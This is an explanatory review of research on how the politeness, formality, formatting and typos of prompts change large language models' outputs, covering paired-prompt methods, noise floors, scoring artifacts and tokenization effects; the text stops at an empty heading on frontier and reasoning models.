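# How language models' outputs change with the politeness, formality and typos of prompts

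## What register is and how its effects on a model are measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes a request in ordinary language and produces a reply. People write such requests in very different ways. Suppose someone has drafted a letter to a landlord and wants one paragraph out of it. The request might go in as any of these:

- Formal: "Remove the second paragraph from the letter reproduced below."
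- Casual: "hey can you cut the 2nd paragraph from this letter"
- Rude: "Cut the second paragraph from this letter, and try not to botch it like last time."
- Full of typos: "Remvoe the secnod paragrpah form the leter below."

A human secretary would probably do much the same thing with all four, but a model's replies may differ in more than one respect. One reply might be incorrect because it drops the wrong paragraph. Others might add commentary, use a less formal tone, or include advice about dealing with landlords. If the model works as an agent, meaning that it can operate other software, it might send the letter in one case and leave it unsent in another. A study that counts only correct answers will miss most of these differences.

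### Register, politeness, formality and surface form

*Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Yang and Carpuat, 2025) follows the usual distinction in linguistics between style, the language habits of a person or group, and register, the variety of language that goes with a situation. For example, the same woman writes one way to the tax office and another to her sister. Formality therefore belongs more with register than with style.

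Formality is how closely a text follows the conventions of careful writing. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a study of email assistants, gives a workable definition: formal requests have complete sentences, standard punctuation and no slang or contractions, while casual ones have contractions, shorthand, lowercase typing or loose punctuation.

Politeness concerns the relation between writer and reader. Polite wording softens the imposition of a request with a "please", an apology, or an "if you don't mind". Linguists have studied politeness systematically since the 1970s and have found no single set of rules for it. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) reviews work on politeness norms that differ between English and German, within a single language, and between email and chat. Experiments may therefore differ in what they count as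 a "polite" prompt.

Surface form, the broadest of these terms, covers everything about how a prompt is written (wording, spelling, layout) but not what it asks for. For example, a stray line break changes a prompt's surface form but not its register.

Politeness and formality are easy to confuse, but a sentence can have either without the other. "can you cut the 2nd paragraph? thanks so much!" is casual and polite. "The second paragraph is superfluous, as any competent assistant would have noticed. Remove it." is formal and rude. In *TyDiP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) trained a classifier to label requests as polite or impolite, then ran it on pairs of informal sentences and their formal rewrites. Both versions got the same label in about 80% of the English pairs, but the formal version got the higher politeness score in 68% of the pairs. Making a prompt more formal therefore tends to make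 it a little more polite, though usually not enough to change its label. Experiments on formality will tend to have this side effect unless they are designed to prevent it.

### From prompt to reply

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "second" is usually a single token, whereas the typo "secnod" is typically split into several. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. Any change to the prompt's text that alters the tokens therefore alters the input to this calculation. Two wordings of the same request lead to the same reply only if training has made them do so, because the mechanism itself does not guarantee it.

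In pretraining, the first of three broad stages of training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It also learns which kinds of language go together, including useful correspondences between registers. For example, *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) attributes models' ability to interpret patients' everyday descriptions to pretraining text from forums and question-and-answer sites, where colloquial wording and medical terms occur side by side. Pretraining also makes the model tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, since text usually does.

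Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it carries out a request instead of simply continuing the text, as a pretrained model might. Preference training rewards replies that people or a grading model prefer. Both can change how register affects the reply. If raters like warm answers to friendly messages, preference training will make warm answers to such messages more likely, whether or not the developers considered this effect.

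### Four routes from wording to output

The simplest way register can affect a reply is by damaging the input. The misspelled request above has "form" instead of "from", so a model has to work out the intended word from context. If it fails, it lacks information and the reply suffers. The damage can also happen outside the language model. Chen and colleagues found that chatty padding in a question pushed the relevant email out of the top five results of a keyword search, so the model never received it. This loss almost disappeared with a different search method.

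Style matching is a model's tendency to reply in the register of the prompt. A request like "hey can you cut the 2nd paragraph" might get "Sure, here you go!", while a formal version might get "The revised letter follows." *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compared models' replies with human ones on several measures of style matching. One was token novelty, which falls as a reply reuses more of the other speaker's vocabulary. Human replies scored 0.757. The pretrained version of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 0.666, so it reused more vocabulary than people did. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.758. Later training evidently reduced the reuse, but instruction-tuned releases of this kind usually include preference training as well, and we can't tell from this comparison which stage caused the change.

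A third possibility is writer inference, in which a model uses wording as evidence about who is writing. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six frontier models three short texts and three real people of known age and gender, and asked which person wrote which text. On the one item where a young writer had used a formal register, most of the models chose wrongly and with high confidence. One deliberately constructed item is weak evidence, but it clearly illustrates models using register as a proxy for age. Such inferences could have practical consequences. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote patients' messages to sound more emotional or more hesitant and found that models' advice on whether to seek care shifted with the tone. Inferring that the writer is an anxious patient would explain this shift, but so would several other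 things.

Lastly, register might change a model's estimate of how literally the writer means the instruction. Formal, exact wording might suggest that the writer wants exactly what the words say, whereas a hasty message might suggest that the writer wants the gist. There is some reason to think that inferring the gist from hasty messages has become more useful. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Politeness markers had declined, and the largest change, 14.9 percentage points, was a move from spelling out the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. This finding is about users, and doesn't show that models adjust to register in this way or that they should. An older corpus study, *SQUINKY!* (2015), found that human ratings of a sentence's formality had very little correlation with how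 much the sentence implied beyond its words. If that holds for instructions, formality alone is weak evidence that the writer means them literally.

### Paired prompts and their main weakness

Researchers isolate the effect of register with paired prompts, which are two versions of one request that differ only in the feature being tested. They give both versions to the same model and score the replies. If *bᵢ* is the score on item *i* with the original wording and *vᵢ* is the score with the rewrite, the effect is the average of *vᵢ* − *bᵢ* over all items. Each item serves as its own control, so hard questions don't bias the comparison.

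Writing prompts that differ only in register is difficult and takes a lot of checking, as the email study shows. Chen and colleagues had a language model write the variants. An automatic check rejected any variant that lost a number or a protected detail such as an address. A second model judged whether the variant still asked for exactly the same thing. Further checks tested whether it had the intended register and, for most registers, whether a real person might type it. Two of the researchers then labelled 120 variants by hand. They agreed on the intent of every variant, but on the register of only 82.5% and on whether the text sounded human for only 80%.

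They also included plain rewrites, which change the words without adding any marked register and so should have no effect. Of twelve such comparisons on their main model, GPT-5.6 Terra, eleven showed no statistically significant change. In the twelfth, shortening instructions that were already terse lowered the score by 9 points.

Even so, a rewrite seldom changes only one thing. An example in a 2021 survey, *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, makes "You are wrong" more polite by changing it to "I think you might be mistaken". The new sentence also expresses less certainty, so a model that responds differently to it may be responding to the lower certainty. For casual rewrites, *How You Ask Matters!* (2026) used an instruction that calls for colloquial openings, slang and idioms throughout the sentence, which is likely to make a query longer and perhaps harder to follow.

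In the email study, formal requests lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's scores by 13.9 and 12.2 points on two sets of agent tasks, while casual ones made no significant difference on either. But Chen and colleagues also parsed the sentences and found that the formal rewrites often moved the main verb of the request into a subordinate clause, as in "I would be grateful if you could arrange for the meeting to be moved." This sentence structure may have lowered the scores, in which case formality would matter only because formal writers tend to use it.

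Human experts can also check whether a rewrite has preserved the substance of a prompt. In the medical study, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the rewrite. Averaged over changes of tone and of the patient's gender, accuracy on these cases still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13 points for Qwen2.5-32B, both now old models. The physicians' own accuracy barely changed, though this is largely to be expected when cases are selected by physician agreement. The researchers acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no verdict does not prove that two messages are medically equivalent. A doctor might recommend a visit in both cases but consider one more urgent.

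### The noise floor

The same prompt can produce different replies on different runs, so some differences between replies have nothing to do with wording. The software normally picks each token partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes it always pick the most probable token, but replies from commercial services can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the service is. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add up numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is picked, and everything after it may differ.

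The noise floor is the variation in a model's outputs when a researcher reruns a prompt or makes changes to it that carry no meaning. An effect of register has to be distinguishable from this variation. Measuring the part that comes from reruns takes many repetitions of the same prompt. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) ran 50 unchanged prompts 30 times each on four model configurations within one day, a total of 6,000 runs before comparing any wordings.

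How much harmless rewording raises the noise floor is less settled. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 tasks ten times each at temperature 0 on two Llama models and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks ever switched between pass and fail. They then made four changes to the prompts' surface form, such as collapsing white space or putting neutral labels around the request. Average accuracy hardly changed (for Gemini, it stayed between 80% and 82%), but some tasks began to fail and others began to pass. The researchers put the resulting spread at 11 to 58 times the spread from reruns.

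Those multiples look too large. The rerun figure measures the variation of a whole score over 150 tasks, whereas the rewording figure measures the variation of single tasks, which is bound to be bigger. The published accuracies and spreads imply that two surface variants disagreed on roughly 3% to 4% of Gemini's outcomes, against about 1% for two identical runs. For the larger Llama model, both figures are about 1%. Rewording therefore changes outcomes more than rerunning does for some models, but may not for others. This fits *SCHEDBench* (2026), a test on scheduling problems, in which paraphrasing the problem changed most models' results about as much as random variation did. An experimenter who reports that rude prompts change accuracy by a point or two needs to show that a neutral rewording does not do the same.

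### Accuracy and interpretation

If the letter's third paragraph begins "For that reason", referring to something in the second, a request to delete the second paragraph can be read in two ways. On a literal reading, the model does only what the words say, so it deletes the paragraph and leaves "For that reason" referring to nothing. On a liberal reading, the model does what the writer probably wanted, so it also repairs the opening of the third paragraph. Neither reading is always right, because a tenant in a hurry would be glad of the repair, but a lawyer who had agreed the remaining text with the other side might be furious.

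An experimenter could test whether register shifts a model between these readings by sending the formal and casual versions many times and counting how often the reply includes the repair. A multiple-choice question can't reveal this shift when both readings lead to the same answer. If a model is asked which planet is the largest and told to answer with a letter, it will give the letter for Jupiter whether it reads the instruction literally or liberally. Even if politeness completely changed how the model read instructions, its score on a thousand such questions might not change. If the score did fall, damaged input or noise could be the cause.

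Agent tasks come closer because the model has to decide what to do, but the usual scoring still doesn't distinguish misreading a request from failing to carry it out. An indirect request is phrased as a question or statement, such as "I don't see Friday's meeting on my calendar." An agent that replies "That's right, it isn't there" has read the sentence literally. If the answer key expects a new calendar entry, this reply gets the same failing score as one from an agent that couldn't work out which meeting the user meant.

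## Formatting changes that carry no meaning

Some formatting changes, such as replacing "Passage:" with "PASSAGE -" before a text, reveal almost nothing about the writer's mood, education or hurry. Such changes are therefore a useful baseline for register effects, because they show how much a model's output can change without any inference about the writer.

### The 2023 study of format spread

Most later work on the subject builds on *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The paper used few-shot prompts, which give a model an instruction, one or more solved examples, and a new question in the same layout as the examples.

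The researchers treated a format as a set of fields. Each field has a name ("Passage"), a separator (a colon and a space, for instance) and a slot for the text, and a string such as a line break joins the fields. Multiple-choice tasks also need list markers, which might be letters, digits or Roman numerals, in round or square brackets. The researchers collected common values for each part and wrote a small grammar that combines them. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same field names, ignoring capitalization. "Answer" can therefore become "ANSWER" but not "Response". They kept the solved examples and their order fixed for each task.

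The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus the accuracy of the worst. In one task with the fields "comment" and "answer", accuracy was 61.4% with the field names in capitals and 71.4% in lower case. If these were the only two formats, the spread would be 10 points. A third format at 65% would leave it at 10, while one at 58% would raise it to 13.4. Testing more formats can widen the spread but can't narrow it, so a spread over ten formats isn't comparable with a spread over 320.

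Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers per task. Sclar and colleagues needed far fewer because they used Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options of unknown quality. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution, wide at first, over its accuracy. In each round it draws a random value from every distribution, picks the format with the highest draw, tests that format on a small batch of new questions (20 in their comparison of methods), and updates its distribution. It soon stops picking formats that do badly. The program uses half the answers to find the best format and the other half to find the worst in the same way. With 51,200 answers, this came within 1 point of the true spread, whereas dividing them equally among the formats missed by 4 points.

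The main experiment covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats for each. Across Llama 2 and Falcon models, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest spread reported for Llama 2 13B was 76 points. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

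The effects also showed little pattern. Capital letters in field names lowered accuracy by 10 points in the example above, but raised it from 37.2% to 44.1% in another task. The researchers also looked at chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last. Accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both steps in about a third of the chains, which is what you would expect if the three accuracies were in random order. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

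### Why such small changes matter

The separator in a few-shot prompt marks where one example ends and the next begins, so it carries information even if it carries none about the writer. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that naming the separator in the prompt improved average performance, presumably because the model no longer had to infer which character was the separator.

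Formatting can also affect outputs by changing how a prompt is split into tokens. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using nine versions of each prompt that differed only in a meaningless ending. The share of problems solved ranged from 0% to 34%. Two of the endings, a space with a line break and a double line break, brought it close to zero. Tokenizers often merge a run of white space into one token, so a prompt that stops partway through such a run can give the model a sequence of tokens that was rare in its training.

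A format can also bias a model towards particular answers whatever the question. In a task with four possible labels, Sclar and colleagues raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% by removing the colons after the field names. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a model at 4.3% is probably choosing a label that is seldom correct. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy for this kind of bias. It estimates how strongly a model favours each label over a batch of questions, then subtracts that preference before picking an answer. This significantly reduced the spread in accuracy between formats for six of eight models, so label bias probably causes some of that spread. The remedy did less well when one label was correct 90% of the time, because the subtraction then removed a justified preference.

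### Sensitivity created by the scoring

All these figures depend on how answers are scored. Exact matching compares the model's reply with the expected text. In likelihood scoring, the model's choice is the permitted answer to which it assigns the highest probability, regardless of what it would write.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that these methods create much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. One multiple-choice template asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will put most of its first-token probability on "I". The permitted answers share the little that remains, and their ranking may be a poor indicator of which option the model would have named.

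Matching exact words fails more visibly. A program that counts shared words gives the reply "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

As an alternative, Hua and colleagues gave a second language model the question, the reference answer and each reply, and asked whether the reply matched the reference answer in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, was 28 points under likelihood scoring and 0.5 with the judge. For an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, it fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, so better models alone don't explain the more stable results. On a mathematics benchmark where the matching program already recognised equivalent expressions, the program's ranking of models was about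 as stable as the judge's.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, reports an extreme case. He put the same questions into five "wrappers", templates that also specify the form of the answer. The average gap between the best and worst wrapper was 76 points for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, and 2.4 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. When the wrapper asked for a bare JSON object (a standard data format) without markdown, Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with the markdown symbols that open a block of code. The scoring program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of its replies, so its measured accuracy of 0.7% is very weak evidence of whether it knew the answers. Mehta also capped replies at 24 tokens, which left hardly any room for reasoning when a wrapper asked for it before the answer.

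Likelihood scoring can also reduce measured sensitivity, as Seleznyov and colleagues found when they compared it with exact matching of generated text. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats averaged 16 points with exact matching and 1.5 with likelihood scoring. The two studies probably got different results because they used different templates. Seleznyov and colleagues used a layout like Sclar's, in which solved examples show that the label comes straight after the last field, so the program checks for the answer in the right place. Several of Hua's templates ask for a sentence around the answer.

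No one seems to have published a direct reply to Hua and colleagues, but their own data limit their claim. Three students marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. Correctness changed with the template for 27% of the questions overall and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The averages are stable largely because gains on some questions offset losses on others. This is reassuring for someone comparing models, but less so for someone who asks a single question once. The templates also differed in wording, so formatting alone may have changed correctness on fewer questions.

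The choice of judge also affects the results. The standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points when it graded its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini graded them. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how sensitive judges themselves are to prompts. Grading by meaning also discards evidence of how literally models read instructions. Phi-4 was explicitly told not to use markdown but mostly did. A strict scoring program marks such an answer incorrect, and a judge of meaning would usually overlook the markdown, so experimenters need a separate count of how often the model followed the instruction.

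### Newer models

There is little sign that the spread has shrunk for small open models. Seleznyov and colleagues used Sclar's format components to test Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, all from 2024. With likelihood scoring, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats averaged 1.5 to 3 points for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the accuracies are normally distributed, this corresponds to a spread of roughly 5 to 9 points over ten formats, close to the 7.5 points from 2023.

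Larger commercial models appear steadier. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to both ends of each prompt. The models could reason freely before giving a letter in a marked place, so a program could find the answer without matching the whole reply. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, without solved examples:

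| Model | Unchanged | Quotation marks | Spaces | Line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 80.1 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 21.9 | 39.9 | 40.2 |

The gap between the best and worst accuracy is 3.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.6 for GPT-5, compared with 5 to 22 for the open models. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gaps include random variation. Claude's accuracy rose by 1.5 points with added spaces, and since there is no obvious reason for spaces to help, differences of about that size may be due to chance.

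Scoring may again explain some of the large drops. With solved examples in the prompt, quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 10.7%, well below chance, so many of its replies probably contained no letter that the program could extract.

Spaces around punctuation lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 3.7 points and Claude's by 0.2. But adding a persona or paraphrasing the question also lowered GPT-5's accuracy, by about 4 to 6 points. Since these different changes had similar effects, the cause may be something the runs had in common, and the spaces may have had little effect.

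These gaps are less than half of GPT-3.5's median spread of 6.4, but the studies' methods differ too much to show that the problem has shrunk by that amount. Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats and took the extremes for each task separately. Romanou and colleagues tried three kinds of padding and averaged over benchmarks before comparing scores, so gains on some benchmarks could cancel losses on others. A more cautious conclusion is that simple padding moves the average scores of strong 2025 models by a few points at most. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, also had steady averages in the noise floor audit.

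### Reading a register effect of a few points

Suppose an experimenter puts a polite sentence before every question in one condition and a rude sentence in the other, and accuracy differs by 2 points. The prompts also differ in tokens and layout, so accuracy would probably differ somewhat even if politeness itself had no effect.

The spread overstates this accidental difference because it compares the best format with the worst. If scores follow a bell curve, two formats picked at random differ on average by a little over a third of the spread over ten formats. Sclar's median spread of 7.5 points therefore implies an average accidental gap of about 2.7 points, enough to account for the experimenter's result. For the models in Hua's study, on ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the same calculation gives 0.4 to 1.2 points. A 2-point effect would be larger than that, although a single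 pair of prompts could still differ by 2 points by chance.

If every question comes with the same polite or rude sentence, adding questions makes each prompt's score more precise but doesn't remove any accidental advantage of one sentence, because that advantage applies to every question. The experimenter needs several polite sentences and several rude ones, preferably in more than one layout. With five of each instead of one, the accidental gap between the two averages shrinks by a factor of about 2.2. Studies that rewrite each question individually have less of this problem because the quirks of single rewrites tend to cancel out, unless the rewriting model keeps using the same phrases.

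Scoring can produce a false register effect too. A model might apologize in reply to a rude prompt before giving the answer letter, and a program that expects the letter first would mark a correct answer wrong. Reporting the share of replies the program can't parse for each register would expose the problem.

The direction of an effect also helps to distinguish the effects of wording from those of formatting. The same format change can raise accuracy on one task and lower it on another, and format effects correlate only weakly between models. If rude wording lowers accuracy by 2 points across many different rude sentences, on several models and most tasks, formatting is a poor explanation, even though many single format changes have larger effects.

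## Typos and misspellings

Unlike a formatting change, which leaves every word of a request intact, a typo can remove information. If "meet at 5" becomes "meet at 6", no reader can tell that the writer meant 5. Most typos do less harm because a person, at least, can easily tell the intended word from the rest of the sentence.

### From a mistyped word to a wrong answer

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the word "young" as an example:

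- "young", spelled correctly, reaches the model as one token.
- "youneg" reaches it as two, "you" and "neg".

Neither piece has anything to do with age on its own. Somewhere in its long series of layers, the model has to combine the two, with help from the surrounding words, into something close to what "young" would have produced.

*Word Recovery* (2026) examined which layers of a model rebuild a correctly spelled word that has been split into single characters. Gemma 2 9B rebuilt most words in its early layers, whereas Llama 3.2 3B rebuilt some there and many more in its middle and later layers. Within a model family, models with better recovery in early layers were also more robust. Typos are harder to recover from because the pieces no longer spell the word.

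If a model fails to recover the intended word from a misspelling, the rest of its calculation can be correct and the answer still wrong. A model that reads "a youneg swan" as "a [something] swan" and has to name the animal might answer "cob", a male swan, instead of "cygnet", a young one. In a maths problem, a misread word can make the first step wrong, and every later step builds on that error.

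### Switching off the parts that respond to typos

Tsuji's team tested models on naming the word that fits a definition. For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly and with high confidence, so accuracy started at 100%. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the word that mattered most to the answer.

The researchers wanted to find neurons, single values computed inside a layer, that respond to typos in particular. A neuron might respond merely because a word arrives in more pieces than usual. As a control, they therefore also gave the models correctly spelled words in unusual pieces, such as "y" and "oung". A neuron's score was its average activity on mistyped text minus its average on clean or re-split text, whichever was higher. They called the top 0.5% "typo neurons", set their output to zero, and compared the result with switching off the same number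 of random neurons. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model and text | Nothing off | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, clean | 100 | 98 | 84 |
| Gemma 2 2B, one typo | 86 | 87 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B, clean | 100 | 99 | 93 |
| Gemma 2 9B, one typo | 93 | 96 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 27B, clean | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Gemma 2 27B, one typo | 95 | 94 | 91 |

Switching off typo neurons lowered scores by 3 to 13 points on mistyped definitions and by 4 to 16 points on clean ones. In all three models, scores fell at least as much on clean text as on mistyped text. The models therefore need these neurons for ordinary text too, and Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the neurons process grammar and word structure generally. The experiment gives no support to the idea that the models have a separate mechanism for correcting typos.

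The evidence is weaker for attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Removing the heads that behaved most unusually on typos (the "typo heads") lowered the 27B model's accuracy on mistyped text to 67%, but removing the same number of random heads lowered it to 33%. The typo heads mattered more than random ones only in the 2B model.

The location of the typo neurons also varied by model. Gemma 2 had many in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late ones. All had many in the middle layers, which earlier research associates with wider context. The team ran each experiment only once.

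### Is the harm in the splitting or in the altered letters?

A typo changes both the letters and how they split into tokens. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, separated the two using retokenization, which splits the same text into different tokens from the model's vocabulary. They gave OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a small open model, many retokenized versions of each HumanEval programming problem, as well as versions with typos, in which a letter was doubled or replaced with one from a neighbouring key. They changed only the description of what the program should do, or the task text around it, and ran the model at temperature 0, so any variation in its output came from the prompt.

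The model failed most often on the re-split prompts, less often on the mistyped ones, and least often on the unaltered ones, although for the unaltered prompts the researchers had tokens selected partly at random. Re-splitting alone can therefore increase failures, even when every letter is correct.

Typos did better than retokenization, but this doesn't show that altered letters are harmless. The retokenization program chose at random among all the ways of cutting a word, including cuts into very small pieces, and the re-split prompts contained more tokens than the mistyped ones. Jain and colleagues think typos did better because visible changes to the text led the model to more varied solutions. I think a simpler explanation is that the typos split words into fewer pieces. A comparison with equal numbers of tokens would test this.

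Both typos and re-splitting shifted the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. During pretraining, the size of this shift settled at a low value in the earlier layers but grew in the final layer. The model therefore develops some tolerance of damaged text without being trained for it, but this tolerance is incomplete in the final layer, where the model chooses its next word.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for length by padding clean questions with neutral words until they had as many tokens as mistyped ones. On 500 school maths problems from GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4% on the original text, 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with keyboard typos and 68.2% with swapped letters. The researchers conclude that the loss comes from fragmentation, the splitting of words into more tokens, and not from length. But the 2-point gap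 between padding and keyboard typos is within chance on 500 questions, and swapped letters caused as much fragmentation as keyboard typos while lowering the score by only 1.2 points. Keyboard typos lowered the model's score by 5.2 points in this test, but by 18 points at the same typo rate in the study's main experiment and by 38 points in a test on 100 questions.

Their analysis of 4,160 cases is better evidence. In it, fragmentation was the best single predictor of which correct answers would become wrong, although badly fragmented words may also have lost the most information.

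Zhu and colleagues also tried to reverse the effects of typos inside the model. Restoring the original tokens' representations recovered 56% of Llama's lost accuracy. Restoring only the original attention pattern made accuracy worse, presumably because the model then attended to the right positions, but these still held representations of the wrong tokens. Restoring both recovered 71%. The margins of error are wide, but typos evidently affect how the model uses context as well as how it represents the misspelled word.

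No one yet knows what share of a typical typo's harm comes from splitting. Splitting alone can cause some of the harm, and the altered letters must cause the rest when they make the word ambiguous.

### The MulTypo study

The most detailed study of realistic typos is by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. Their program, MulTypo, imitates typing errors in 12 languages using each language's keyboard layout. It makes four kinds of error:

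- It replaces a letter with its left or right neighbour on the keyboard.
- It adds an extra letter.
- It leaves a letter out.
- It swaps two letters, but only if a trained typist would use different hands for them, since such swaps usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other.

Additions make up about 15% of the errors, and each of the other kinds makes up about 28%. Longer words are more likely to contain an error, and the first letter of a word never changes. The program does not change numbers, whether they are written as digits or as words.

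At least 15 people per language judged whether sentences with typos looked natural. In English, they judged an average of 10.0 of 15 sentences natural when the typos came from MulTypo, which uses the keyboard layout, and 4.8 of 15 when they came from a program that doesn't. MulTypo's sentences were judged natural significantly more often in every language except Arabic.

The researchers tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of nine Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, multiple-choice knowledge questions, school maths and translation. They added typos to the passages and questions, but not to the instructions. The number of typos was 10%, 40% or 70% of the number of words. The study therefore measures how well models read text with typos, but provides little evidence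 of how they interpret instructions with typos.

With 10% typos, the tuned Qwen models' reading comprehension score fell from just over 50 to about 45, while their score on sentence pairs hardly changed. Their maths score fell from about 40 to 27 with 70% typos. Typos lowered scores more in Bengali than in English. At the 10% rate, Bengali scores fell by 10.6% for Gemma and 17.5% for Qwen, relative to their clean scores. English scores fell by 5.6% for Qwen and rose by 2% for Gemma, probably by chance.

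Instruction tuning raised scores on both clean and mistyped text but did not reduce the number of points lost to typos. Tuned Gemma models' maths scores fell from about 48 to 33 at the 40% typo rate, and tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions. Tuning likewise improved results on both clean and re-split prompts in the retokenization study.

Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't reduce the effect of typos either. The researchers tried zero, one, three and five examples, whose questions contained typos but whose answers were correct. Gemma and Qwen scored better with up to three examples, but the gap between their scores on clean and mistyped text stayed about the same.

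### Does size help?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models are somewhat more robust. At the 10% typo rate, the smallest tuned Gemma lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. But both lost roughly 2.3 points, with the smallest falling from about 23.8 to 21.5 and the largest from about 61.4 to 59.1. The large model's percentage loss is smaller because its score started higher. Comparing points isn't fair either, since a small model that is mostly guessing has little to lose.

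The same problem affects *LANTERN* (2026), which found no clear link between size and robustness. On a reasoning benchmark, Phi-4's score fell by 9.79%, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly. Tsuji's experiment avoids the problem because every model scored 100% before typos were added. A single typo lowered the smallest Gemma 2 model's score by 14 points and the largest's by 5. This is the best evidence here that larger models are more robust, although each model was tested on its own set of definitions.

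Size is not the only factor in how well models handle typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on sorting 500 user requests by what the user wanted. Typos lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score by 1.3 points, but they lowered the score of its predecessor of the same size by nearly nine times as much. Other models with reasonable scores lost between 6.9 and 26 points. These figures come from one random set of typos, so the exact ranking may not hold. Typing everything in lower case, which is common in casual messages, did not measurably lower scores.

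### Random, realistic and adversarial typos

Zhao's team compared three sources of error on the tuned Gemma 3 4B in four languages: random letter changes, the keyboard simulation, and real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history that they reversed to put the errors back. These are the scores:

| Task and typo rate | Random | Wikipedia | Keyboard simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
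| Maths, 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Maths, 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Reading, 10% | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
| Reading, 40% | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Reading, 70% | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |

Simulated keyboard errors did the least harm throughout, plausibly because models have seen many real typing errors in pretraining text. The Wikipedia errors are an imperfect test of this explanation, because some of those edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning. At the 10% rate, which is closest to ordinary careless typing, the source of the typos matters less for reading than for maths.

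Adversarial typos are errors that someone selects because they make the model fail. *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which editing a single character lowered Mistral 7B Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K by 5%. Zhu's random keyboard errors lowered the accuracy of a later version of that model from 39.7% to 27.6%, but they affected one word in ten, or several words per question. Results from adversarial typos show how badly a model can fail, but they greatly overstate the effect of an average typo.

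### Frontier and reasoning models

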